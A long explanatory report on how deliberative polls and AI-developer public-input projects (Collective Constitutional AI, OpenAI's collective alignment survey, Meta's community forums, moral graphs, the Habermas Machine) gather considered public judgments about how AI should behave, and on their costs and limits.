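Even if a group participates as effectively as others in discussion, its first answers could be further from its considered ones than other groups' are. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell tested this in Manchester by combining the policy questions into five scores and checking whether age, gender, education, class, race and other characteristics predicted how a person's scores would change. Of the 55 estimates, 4 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 3. Education did not significantly predict change in any score.

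This is the most direct evidence so far on whether groups differ in how far their first answers are from their considered ones, and it suggests that they don't differ much. But it comes from about 300 people who were already better informed than average, and the estimates are imprecise. On police powers, the most educated participants moved an estimated 0.05 further than the least educated, on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference is almost as large as the average change of 0.06, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from zero. The test also measures only net movement, so it would miss a group whose members changed their minds a lot but in opposite directions.

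*Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) found little evidence for critics' suspicion that deliberation favours liberals or conservatives. Coders rated the values expressed in 65 survey statements on which Deliberative Polls had significantly changed opinion. Whether a statement was liberal or conservative had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether support for it rose or fell. Participants did move towards more cosmopolitan statements, which favour cooperation across borders, but the correlation was only 0.21 and just passed a lenient, one-sided test of significance. The correlation was stronger, at 0.43, for statements about how the world works, such as whether free trade creates jobs.

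Gastil and colleagues could use only the 65 statements on which opinion had changed, too few to detect a slight political lean. The results of America in One Room are consistent with theirs, since participants moved left on four subjects and right on the economy. A drift towards cosmopolitan views would not prove bias in any case. People who spend a weekend talking to strangers may come to care more about outsiders because the organisers' choice of setting influenced them, or because they learned something true about other people. Either explanation would fit Europolis, where participants spent three days in a hotel with other Europeans and became more positive about the European Union, which was not on the agenda.

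### Which parts of the design matter?

If Deliberative Polls mostly avoid the conformity and domination found in other discussions, their design may be the reason. Luskin, Sood and colleagues point to three features. Nobody asks the group to reach a decision, so there is less pressure to agree. Moderators discourage people from saying which policy they prefer, and forbid votes and shows of hands, so that nobody can see which way the majority leans. Random groups mix people with different backgrounds and opinions, so more arguments come up and fewer go unchallenged.

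All three are plausible, but the researchers argue for them without testing them. A test would mean running the same poll with and without a vote, or with random and like-minded groups, and comparing the results. The experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues on gender is one of the few that varied the rules this way, and its results complicate the advice. Requiring unanimity helped women when they were few, but it creates the kind of pressure to agree that Luskin, Sood and colleagues expect to produce conformity. Letting everyone answer privately avoids that pressure, but then the others don't need a lone woman's consent and can reach their conclusions without listening to her.

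Moderation is also hard to evaluate, because all the polls have some form of it. In the polls that Goyal and colleagues studied, software put speakers in a queue and limited each turn to 45 seconds when someone else was waiting. The time limit stops confident people from talking for long while others wait, but it can't make shy people join the queue. Human moderators can invite quiet people to speak, but they can also steer the group. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu found that discussion leaders at a national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe strongly influenced their groups' conclusions.

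Random groups can only be as varied as the people who attend. In America in One Room, the share of people who had not gone beyond high school was 11 percentage points lower among participants than among controls. Luskin, Sood and colleagues note that people who know or care little about a topic are especially likely not to attend such events. Their first answers may also be the ones that would change most, but a Deliberative Poll cannot measure that change unless they attend.

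## What kind of opinion have public-input projects for AI collected?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each run large projects to find out how the public thinks AI should behave. Meta used Deliberative Polls, so it collected opinions people had formed after a briefing and a discussion. Anthropic and OpenAI collected quicker answers but tied them more closely to the rules for a model.

| Project | Who took part | What they judged | Information and discussion | What happened to the answers |
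|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Short statements about how AI should behave | Instructions and a page of common questions, but no discussion | Anthropic trained an experimental model on them |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts | No discussion, but participants explained their rankings | OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals |
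| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | 38 proposals | Briefing, small groups and questions to experts | Meta used them alongside expert advice |
| Meta's forum on AI glasses, 2025 | 319 Americans | Proposals about recording, control and data | As above | Stanford reported them to companies and the public |
| Industry-wide forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | Proposals about what agents may do | As above | Six companies took part and received the findings |

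### Voting on short statements

Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report recruiting a sample that resembled the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants learned that their input would become rules for a chatbot. They then voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own.

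Participants had to say that they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In trials without this screening, the researchers received more spam. They thought the screening would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But plenty of people who have heard of ChatGPT never talk about it. The screening probably removed many people who had given AI little thought and whose first answers might have changed most with more information.

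Participants voted on Polis, an open-source platform that governments and researchers use to map opinion in large groups. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that this kind of training could not meet, such as requiring the AI to report illegal activity, leaving 275 statements. The researchers had also written 21 statements themselves, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution, to show participants what a useful statement looked like.

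Polis uses people's votes to place them on a two-dimensional map, with those who vote alike close together, and then divides the map into clusters. Here it found two opinion groups, A and B. The researchers scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus", which for two groups is

(share of A who agree) × (share of B who agree).

A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81, while one that everyone in group A and half of group B support scores 0.5. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement could qualify only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed with it.

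The rule amounts to between-person weighting, though it has nothing to do with who reflects more. If one group has 800 members and the other 200, one person's vote changes the smaller group's percentage by four times as much. The purpose is to stop a majority from overriding a minority, but the rule protects a minority less well if its answers are unstable. Suppose members of A flip 5% of the time and members of B 30%, as in the earlier example of a majority that lost the count:

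| | A's considered support | B's considered support | Score from considered judgments | Score from the recorded votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 100% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.95 × 0.58 = 0.55 |
| Statement 2 | 80% | 95% | 0.76 | 0.77 × 0.68 = 0.52 |

B much prefers the second statement, which ranks first on considered judgments. Random slips shrink the difference between B's two percentages, so the first statement overtakes the second. These numbers are invented, and nobody measured flip rates in the real project.

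The researchers then merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't count for more just because many people had typed it. Ten statements about objectivity became four. They also reworded each statement as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging seems fair, since people could not see everything that others had submitted. But it discards a possible sign of what people cared about most. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave every principle the same weight.

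About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often encouraged good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model, 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. People who compared the two models found them about equally helpful but rated the one with Anthropic's constitution slightly better on harmlessness, by 22 rating points, which means it would win about 53% of comparisons.

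On a test that compares a model's answers with Americans' survey answers, the public model matched every political group two to three points less closely. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. A model can therefore follow people's principles while giving answers less like theirs. The experiment shows that principles from the public can produce a capable model, but the researchers had no direct measure of how closely it followed them.

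Few of the votes can have reflected considered judgment, because people voted on dozens of statements without a briefing, a discussion or examples of how a chatbot would behave under each rule. Other participants' statements may have raised points they hadn't thought of, and writing a statement takes some thought. Still, Huang and colleagues say that letting people deliberate could have produced a "more reflective public voice".

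The researchers also found little polarisation. On the typical statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were about 75 percentage points apart. But it is easy to agree with a statement that doesn't seem to require giving anything up. Under the public constitution, the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities", and the one that is "most kind, honest, objective, and helpful". Neither instruction would have helped much with the woman's angry message to her brother, where a kind reply might have differed from an honest one. Discussion would probably have changed few votes for kindness or honesty, but it could have shown which people would put first. Nobody asked participants to choose between them, and the researchers left the model to resolve such conflicts.

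### Ranking a chatbot's answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that asked people to judge something more concrete, a set of answers to prompts. About a third of participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI chose prompts on which people could reasonably disagree. For each, it generated three answers reflecting different views and added one from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four answers and explained their ranking, in their native language if they liked. They also scored criteria OpenAI had written for judging the answers and wrote some of their own.

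OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which participants had not read, and compared its rankings with the participants' rankings. They agreed about 80% of the time. This figure probably refers to pairs of answers, in which case a random ranking would have agreed 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and expressing uncertainty. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

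The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches public opinion. As OpenAI points out, the model doing the ranking had already been trained on data related to human preferences. It might have agreed with participants fairly often even without the Spec. Comparing its rankings with and without the Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the Spec.

OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one method, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher could pick up points that the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher couldn't read every response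 if OpenAI surveyed far more people.

OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The website LLMBase reports that one adopted change clarified what political discussion the Spec allows. Participants also favoured more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because people could use it for large-scale political targeting. Participants wanted chatbots to be able to write erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI postponed this until it had done more research and product development.

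OpenAI's explanation is close to the usual argument for considered judgments. OpenAI says participants judged each answer in isolation, without weighing erotica, for example, against children's safety or the risk that users would become emotionally reliant on the chatbot. Someone ranking four replies to one political request is also unlikely to think about what happens when a campaign sends a million such requests. These are good reasons not to turn the rankings directly into rules.

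But OpenAI did not go back to the participants with these concerns. Its staff weighed the concerns themselves, so the company's considered judgment replaced the participants' first reactions. Participants might well have agreed with the refusal once they had heard the reasons for it, and a second round of questions could have tested this. OpenAI also did not show participants the final proposals, so a second round could have checked whether it had understood them. The company accepts that future work needs more context and "more time for deliberation".

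### Asking again after a discussion

Meta's forums did survey people a second time. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on the weekend in October 2023 when people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots online. A control group of another 1,108 people only answered the two surveys. The magazine Democracy Technologies observed a discussion in which one participant called the idea of falling in love with a chatbot creepy, then added that it might be a less harmful alternative to prostitution.

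The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people to recruit the participants and controls. A third were interested, and 39% of those invited to the discussions took part. The researchers weighted the results to match each country's population by age, gender and education. But people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may think differently about them than other people do, and weighting cannot correct for that.

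The table shows the percentage in favour of four of the proposals before and after the event:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if users don't know | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| They should use past conversations if users know and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| They should say that they are bots in every response | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |
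| Informed users should be free to use them in any way, including for romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |

Some of the increases seem to come from people who had no opinion at first. In the United States, support for the second proposal rose by 11 percentage points, while the share answering "don't know" fell by 8 and opposition fell by 3. The event may have helped people form opinions at least as often as it changed existing ones.

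These are changes in participants' own answers, so they include any ordinary fluctuation in those answers. The large German shift on romance needs particular caution because participants started at 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.8 for the German control group. They ended at 4.3. If their low starting point was partly due to chance, their average would probably have risen somewhat without any discussion.

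Some groups appear to have moved more than others. Support for using past conversations without users' knowledge fell by about 30 points among Brazilians aged 18 to 24, compared with 11 points among Brazilians overall. The younger group's first answers may therefore have been unusually far from their considered ones, but it included only about 50 people. The differences by education are even less certain. Chang and colleagues report that Spanish participants with only primary schooling differed from everyone else, but that group made up 1% of the 414 Spaniards, or about four people. The equivalent group in the United States had about eleven. There were enough people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't to compare the two groups, and their views generally moved closer together.

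Meta and Stanford held another forum in 2024, on AI agents, with participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% after the forum, according to Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. Trying a chatbot gives people information that no briefing can fully replace, but it also means that the product they were judging may have partly shaped some people's later opinions.

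The next forum, in November 2025, was about AI glasses, which Meta sells. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that the share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose from 38% to 47%. That share also rose in all nine national samples from 2023 and 2024. An AI company organised all of these events, so readers may wonder whether they were promotional. In 2025, one participant in five agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

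But the participants did not simply become more favourable to the product:

| Opinion about AI glasses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose glasses that decide for themselves what to record | 55% | 73% |
| Want to control when the glasses process and record their surroundings | 73% | 86% |
| Want workplaces and schools to set rules for their own premises | 63% | 80% |
| Want no rules for using the glasses in public | 36% | 24% |

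A promotional event would be unlikely to increase support for restrictions this much. An outside advisory committee vetted the briefing, and participants may have become more hopeful about AI but warier of particular uses because they learned about both.

Participants did not learn much about how AI works. After the event, 55% could say what it means for a language model to hallucinate, up from 38%, but only 13% knew what kind of data such models use, up from 12%. Someone can have a considered view about being filmed by a stranger's glasses without knowing this, but that knowledge matters more for questions about what companies should do with the data.

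More than half of the participants prepared with a chatbot that answered questions using only the briefing materials. A chatbot is convenient for people who don't want to read a long document, and restricting its sources reduces the risk of outside influence. But the chatbot could still give some arguments more prominence than others, which matters when participants are forming judgments about AI.

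The 2025 forum also gives mixed evidence on whether discussion brings groups closer to agreement. People in cities, suburbs and rural areas differed significantly on ten proposals before the forum and on only two afterwards. But people with different levels of education differed on one proposal before and on seven afterwards. For example, those whose education ended with high school were more willing than graduates to let companies decide how people use AI glasses at work or school. These results are tentative because only about 14 participants had not finished high school, and none of the differences between particular pairs of groups was statistically significant.

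Considered opinion can also change between events. After discussion, 54% of the American participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive effect on their lives, compared with 47% in 2025. The two groups were different people, and AI had changed in the meantime. A developer that based its rules on the 2023 result would still have needed to consult the public again.

The industry-wide forum took place in the same month as the one on glasses. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* says that Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in it. Participants favoured using AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were more open to these if the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than infer them from language or location. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People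 Shaping AI* says that civil society groups and academics checked the briefing for balance, and that more companies would join a forum in 2026. Both summaries describe the opinions participants reached but not how much those opinions had changed.

Of the developers' projects described here, only these forums surveyed the same people before and after a discussion. Researchers have also done so without focusing on a company's products. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's law about automated decisions, with 202 people from across the country, 52 from Colorado, and control groups.

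### Who decides what goes into the rules now?

Meta says in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that it designed the chatbot forum to complement what it hears from experts, academics and others, which leaves it free to decide which results to act on. McMullan and Frazier found in August 2026 that only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone documents that they use to specify values in training (Claude's constitution and the Model Spec). Meta collected the most considered opinions, but it has no comparable public document in which people could look for them.

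Members of the public can raise issues for OpenAI to consider in its Model Spec, but they have no vote on the result. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can comment on the Spec or propose changes, dozens have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company says it has made many changes in response to public feedback, which it gets from feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather "democratic inputs".

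Another obstacle is that Deliberative Polls are slow. When OpenAI describes how its models should behave, it usually tries to look no more than three months ahead. Stanford's report on the glasses forum appeared in June 2026, seven months after the event. A developer could still use Deliberative Polls for principles that change slowly, such as how to balance kindness and honesty, and leave details to its staff.

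Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) called that project an experiment and compared the public's principles with Claude's constitution at the time. Anthropic has since replaced that constitution with a much longer one, which its employees mostly wrote. McMullan and Frazier note that no independent body settles disputes about what such documents mean. Even if the public had written the principles, the company would decide how to apply them.

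Campaigners for citizens' assemblies want the public to have a more regular role in decisions, though mainly those of governments and international bodies. In these assemblies, people hear evidence, discuss it over several meetings and write recommendations together. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants local assemblies and worldwide deliberation to be central to international AI governance. In July 2026, it published recommendations for including citizens in the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations process. In September, it scheduled workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies.

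In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) introduces an interview with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and notes that polls give only a broad indication of how people would judge different proposals for regulation. An assembly can go further because its members can combine proposals or write new ones. OpenAI's participants could suggest criteria for judging answers, and Anthropic's could submit statements, but neither group could negotiate a compromise. Meta's participants could discuss the trade-offs, but in the final survey they still rated proposals that the organisers had written.

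## Can reflection be built into the collection of feedback?

Meta's forums gave people information, discussion and a second chance to answer, but they needed experts, moderators and many hours of each participant's time. Several research teams have tried to get some of the same benefits in about an hour by using a language model as an interviewer, mediator or guide. Researchers have tested four of these methods with real participants, but each time they took their last measurement in the same session as the reflection. Their results can show that people changed their answers or liked the process, but not that they would stand by the outcome a month later. The follow-up survey of the Dallas participants showed that the apparent success of that weekend did not last.

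### Judging which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) start from questions that divide people, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviews each participant about what the chatbot should take into account. If someone replies with a slogan, GPT-4 asks what they paid attention to when they faced a similar choice, or what a person they admire would pay attention to. It then writes a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant can edit.

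Participants also compare values, because a chatbot needs a way to choose when two cards conflict. GPT-4 picks two related cards and writes a story about a fictional person who moves from one value to the other. Each participant reads three of these stories and says whether the person became wiser. If most say yes, the two cards are linked for that kind of situation. Klingefjord and colleagues call the resulting set of links a moral graph.

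For the angry message, one card might be about helping people stand up for themselves, and another about helping them say what they mean without doing damage they will regret. If most participants thought someone who moved from the first to the second had become wiser, the chatbot would follow the second when a user is furious with a relative. Anthropic's participants never had to choose between kindness and honesty in this way.

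The researchers use PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages, to find the winning value. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D also receives some of the support that A gained from B. Some values carry more weight than others, so the weight of a vote depends on which values it connects, not on who casts it.

The researchers tried this with 500 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and politics. Participants took a median of 15 minutes and together produced 85 values and 100 links. They each saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. In the abortion case, the researchers tracked the value expressed most often by women who had considered an abortion. It rose towards the top as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes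 instead. This is encouraging, but it concerns a single value, which came up in about 13 of these women's 60 conversations.

The participants decide which changes count as wiser, but the researchers define wisdom, drawing on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. By this definition, one value is wiser than another if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other. The wiser value might clarify what the other was really about, or balance it against further concerns. Some people would reject this definition. For example, a believer who thinks scripture settles the question may not regard obedience as something to be balanced or outgrown.

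GPT-4 also strongly influences the result, because it was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A participant who agrees may be recognising wisdom or may just be persuaded by a well-told story. Only one small set of links formed a circle, and Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign of coherence. But GPT-4 could have produced the same order by writing stories that consistently favoured one direction. Showing half the participants each story in reverse would help to separate the two explanations. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know by how much.

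### Drafting a statement together

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, works with groups instead of individuals. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts 16 statements that might represent the whole group. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule uses these predictions to pick a winner. The system repeats this several times to produce a few statements, which the participants rank themselves. They then write private criticisms of the statement the group ranked highest, and rank a set of revised statements. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

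In 75 groups, the researchers compared the system with a human mediator, a participant they had trained and offered a bonus for writing popular statements. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words on average, against 105), but people still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

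Discussion through the machine also brought groups closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares on the two sides, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one net switch in every five discussions. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer together, so seeing other people's views was not enough to produce the effect.

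The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority, and an analysis of the wording found that their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, this rose to 0.36, more than the minority's share of the group. People's own views still drifted towards the majority, which grew in about 30% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

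In a further trial, a group of 200 people that resembled the UK population discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%. Views on Brexit did not change. The Manchester poll had also made people less keen on prison, and its organisers suspected that facts about British prisons were responsible. The Habermas Machine's participants had no briefing or experts, so if facts caused their shift, they must have supplied those facts themselves.

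The results count only partly as considered judgments, because participants got arguments and a little time but no checked information. Several of the same researchers acknowledge in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) that they set aside the quality of information. They also warn that seeking approval from much larger groups could produce short, bland statements.

Other critics object to the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of target, training data and voting rule already implies a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation, which is mostly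 absent when people write alone to a machine.

Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, even if they don't share every view in it. This answers the worry about forced agreement well, but it makes the method less useful to an AI developer. Everyone could approve a statement that some people want chatbots to be blunt and others want them to be gentle, and the developer still wouldn't know how the chatbot should behave.

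### Guiding one person's reflection

A developer could also help each annotator think and leave the combining until later. In Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, 21 participants watched a computer-controlled character pick apples on a small grid and judged whether it was behaving respectfully towards the others. Each participant explained their verdicts on a few varied examples. A language model then guessed which features they were relying on, suggested others, and asked whether these mattered. Next, it looked for the example it was least sure about, using the formula

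1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₀|,

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities it gave to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Once the participant had explained that example too, the model used the whole conversation to judge new cases as that person would.

The model's judgments matched participants' own labels 68% of the time, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The same model scored 59% when it had the explained examples but not the reflective part of the conversation. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare, and the model scored 65% with the reflective part and 53% without it.

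Blair and colleagues conclude that structured reflection helps. But everyone went through the dialogue before labelling the test cases, so the comparison shows only that the model predicts people better when it has more of their conversation, not that the dialogue improved their judgment. People also took just 14 to 16 seconds to label each test case, so the researchers were scoring the method on how well it predicted quick answers. Plain labels sometimes did better. In the car study, a small network trained on 30 of a person's labels reached 79%, and those labels would have taken about seven minutes, compared with 18 for the dialogue.

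Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, looked more directly at whether reflection changes what people want from a chatbot. Five of their 15 participants were computer science students who worked on a task for AI annotators, and the others worked on philosophy or poetry. Each of the five picked a difficult request, such as one for help cheating in an exam, spent about ten minutes ranking four possible answers, and described the ideal answer.

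Participants then spent about 35 minutes exploring a "conceptual multiverse", a tree of decisions that leads to many different answers. The first decision is about what the user is trying to do. A landlord who asks how to push out a tenant without a formal lease may want the lawful procedure, may be planning something illegal, or may just be venting. Later decisions cover what harm could follow and how to respond. Participants marked paths through the tree as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable. The average tree had 173 decisions and 394 answers.

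Afterwards, two of the five participants changed their ideal answer. One had wanted the chatbot to state the harm immediately when asked about skin-whitening products, and now preferred that it give the background and ask what the user wanted to explore. Another had wanted it to ask about the user's religious tradition before discussing whether homosexuality is a sin, and added a neutral overview as a second ideal answer. The other three kept their answers but added considerations or an offer of help. One of these three had changed their mind twice about whether the chatbot should polish an essay praising colonialism before returning to a refusal, so a survey before and after would have recorded no change.

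Three of the five became more confident and two became less confident. One of the two explained, "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident." A developer who treated confidence as a sign of reflection would have scored this person lower, even though reflection had caused the drop in confidence. The study is tiny, though, and the multiverse always came second, so another 35 minutes with the original four answers might also have changed some minds.

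### Is the interviewer steering the answer?

In all four methods, a language model chooses some of what people think about. Five participants in the apple study said they had reconsidered their idea of respect because of features the model had suggested. In the multiverse, a model wrote the options, and people can choose between them but not add their own. Ye and colleagues had models check each decision for missing alternatives, and based the checks for AI annotation on conversations with a single alignment researcher. One philosophy student worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure that I was subjected to", but found the exercise very helpful overall.

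A human moderator can steer people too, as the discussion leaders in São Tomé did. But different moderators are likely to steer in different directions, so many of their effects will cancel out. If one model interviews everybody, any slant it has will affect the whole sample in the same way, and recruiting more people won't reduce it.

Tessler and colleagues tested for steering by checking whether groups that saw more statements leaning one way moved further in that direction, and found no significant link. This is useful evidence against one kind of bias, but because the test relies on differences between groups, it would miss a slant that was equally strong in all of them. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes using Deliberative Polls as a benchmark for how language models change people's views. That would help catch a uniform slant, but a model could still use worse arguments to move people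 in the same direction as a balanced briefing would.

A more direct test would randomly assign participants to interviewers built on different models, or to one instructed to lean a particular way, and compare the values they end up with. If the results differed much, the values collected would reflect the interviewer as well as the public. This matters most when the interviewer is closely related to the model under discussion. Klingefjord and colleagues used GPT-4 to ask people how a chatbot like ChatGPT should behave. OpenAI makes both and supported the work.

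The choice of interviewer also affects who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI. A project that uses AI to ask the public about AI could therefore lose many of the people with the strongest doubts.

### What does a considered judgment cost?

The HH-RLHF dataset contains about 160,800 comparisons for training reward models. The table shows how long it would take to collect that many judgments if each took as long as in the studies above, and what this would cost if participants earned $20 an hour:

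| Kind of judgment | Time for each | Total hours | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick label in the apple study | 16 seconds | 730 | $15,000 |
| One person's part in a Habermas Machine discussion | 15 minutes | 40,200 | $804,000 |
| Exploring one request in the conceptual multiverse | 35 minutes | 93,800 | $1.9 million |

The figure in the first row is too low for chatbot answers, which take longer to read than a grid of apples. Even so, careful judgments clearly cost tens of times as much as quick ones. The largest developers could afford them, although recruiting a varied public to do roughly 20 to 47 years of full-time work would be harder than paying for it. Deliberative Polls do not obviously take more time per judgment. Participants in Manchester spent ten and a half hours in discussion and answered 52 policy questions, or about 12 minutes per question, not counting travel or the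 time of experts and moderators.

Collecting more quick answers is a more efficient way to reduce random error than asking people to reflect. Suppose reflection cut a group's flip rate from 30% to 5%. Each considered judgment would then be worth about five quick ones ((0.9/0.4)² ≈ 5.1), but at 15 minutes it would take 55 times as long. Reflection is worth the extra time when it would move people's answers in a consistent direction, because collecting more quick answers cannot reveal that shift.

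A developer could find out where people's considered answers differ from their quick ones by collecting both for a random sample of comparisons. A thousand considered judgments at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, and would be enough to estimate the overall rate of disagreement to within about three percentage points. But if the developer wanted separate figures for ten groups of people on ten kinds of request, each figure would rest on only ten judgments and could be off by 30 points.

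Researchers can also apply each judgment to more answers. The moral graph took about 125 hours of participants' time in total, and a language model could use its values to rate any number of answers. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest this but had not yet tested a model trained that way. One annotator in the multiverse study noticed that a single bad assumption had spoiled every answer that followed from it, and asked to mark them all at once. If 35 minutes of marking could be extended to all 394 answers in an average tree, each answer would take about five seconds of a person's time. Someone would have to check that people agreed with the verdicts they had not given themselves.

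### Letting a model do the reflecting

An even cheaper option would be to skip the reflection and have a model predict what people would conclude from it. Coherent extrapolated volition is the most ambitious version of this idea, but a developer could more modestly predict how a particular annotator would answer after a weekend of discussion.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested such predictions against a real case, a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers created simulated citizens from the records of real survey respondents, gave them summaries of the arguments, and had them debate in 83 groups of six. Among the real participants who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57% at the start and 59% both after they had studied the materials and after three days of deliberation. In four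 versions of the simulation, support started between 29% and 70% and ended between 31% and 49%.

All four simulated debates ended with a majority against the reactors, whereas a clear majority of the real panel was in favour. In one version, support fell by 18 points during the debate, a stage at which real opinion barely moved. Having the simulated citizens debate did not reliably bring them closer to the real ones than having each reflect alone. The overall result should be easier to predict than individuals' views, since mistakes about different people can cancel out.

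On a public website called Habermolt, AI agents deliberate for absent users. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, compared opinions that agents wrote from a stored profile of their user with opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. The profile-based opinions were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the interview-based ones, where 1 means no measurable difference. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Agents with longer profiles did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, but the pattern suggests that the agents partly gave the language model's usual view of a topic instead of their user's.

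Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. The rest may have been satisfied or may never have looked. When a user does make a correction, the website cannot distinguish a misrepresentation by the agent from a change of mind, so Low and colleagues suggest asking the user. A developer trying to predict considered judgments would need to know which it was, because only a change of mind could show the effect of reflection.

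Predictions could also be worse for some groups than for others. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that the model that predicts rankings inside the Habermas Machine may be less accurate for people who normally speak another language or a non-standard form of English, and for people who find it hard to put their views into words. Participants in the Habermas Machine have some protection against this because they rank and criticise the statements themselves. If a prediction replaces a person's reflection altogether, that person has no such chance to correct it. A model that has little data about someone is also likely to predict typical views, so it would tend to be wrong about people whose reflection leads somewhere unusual.

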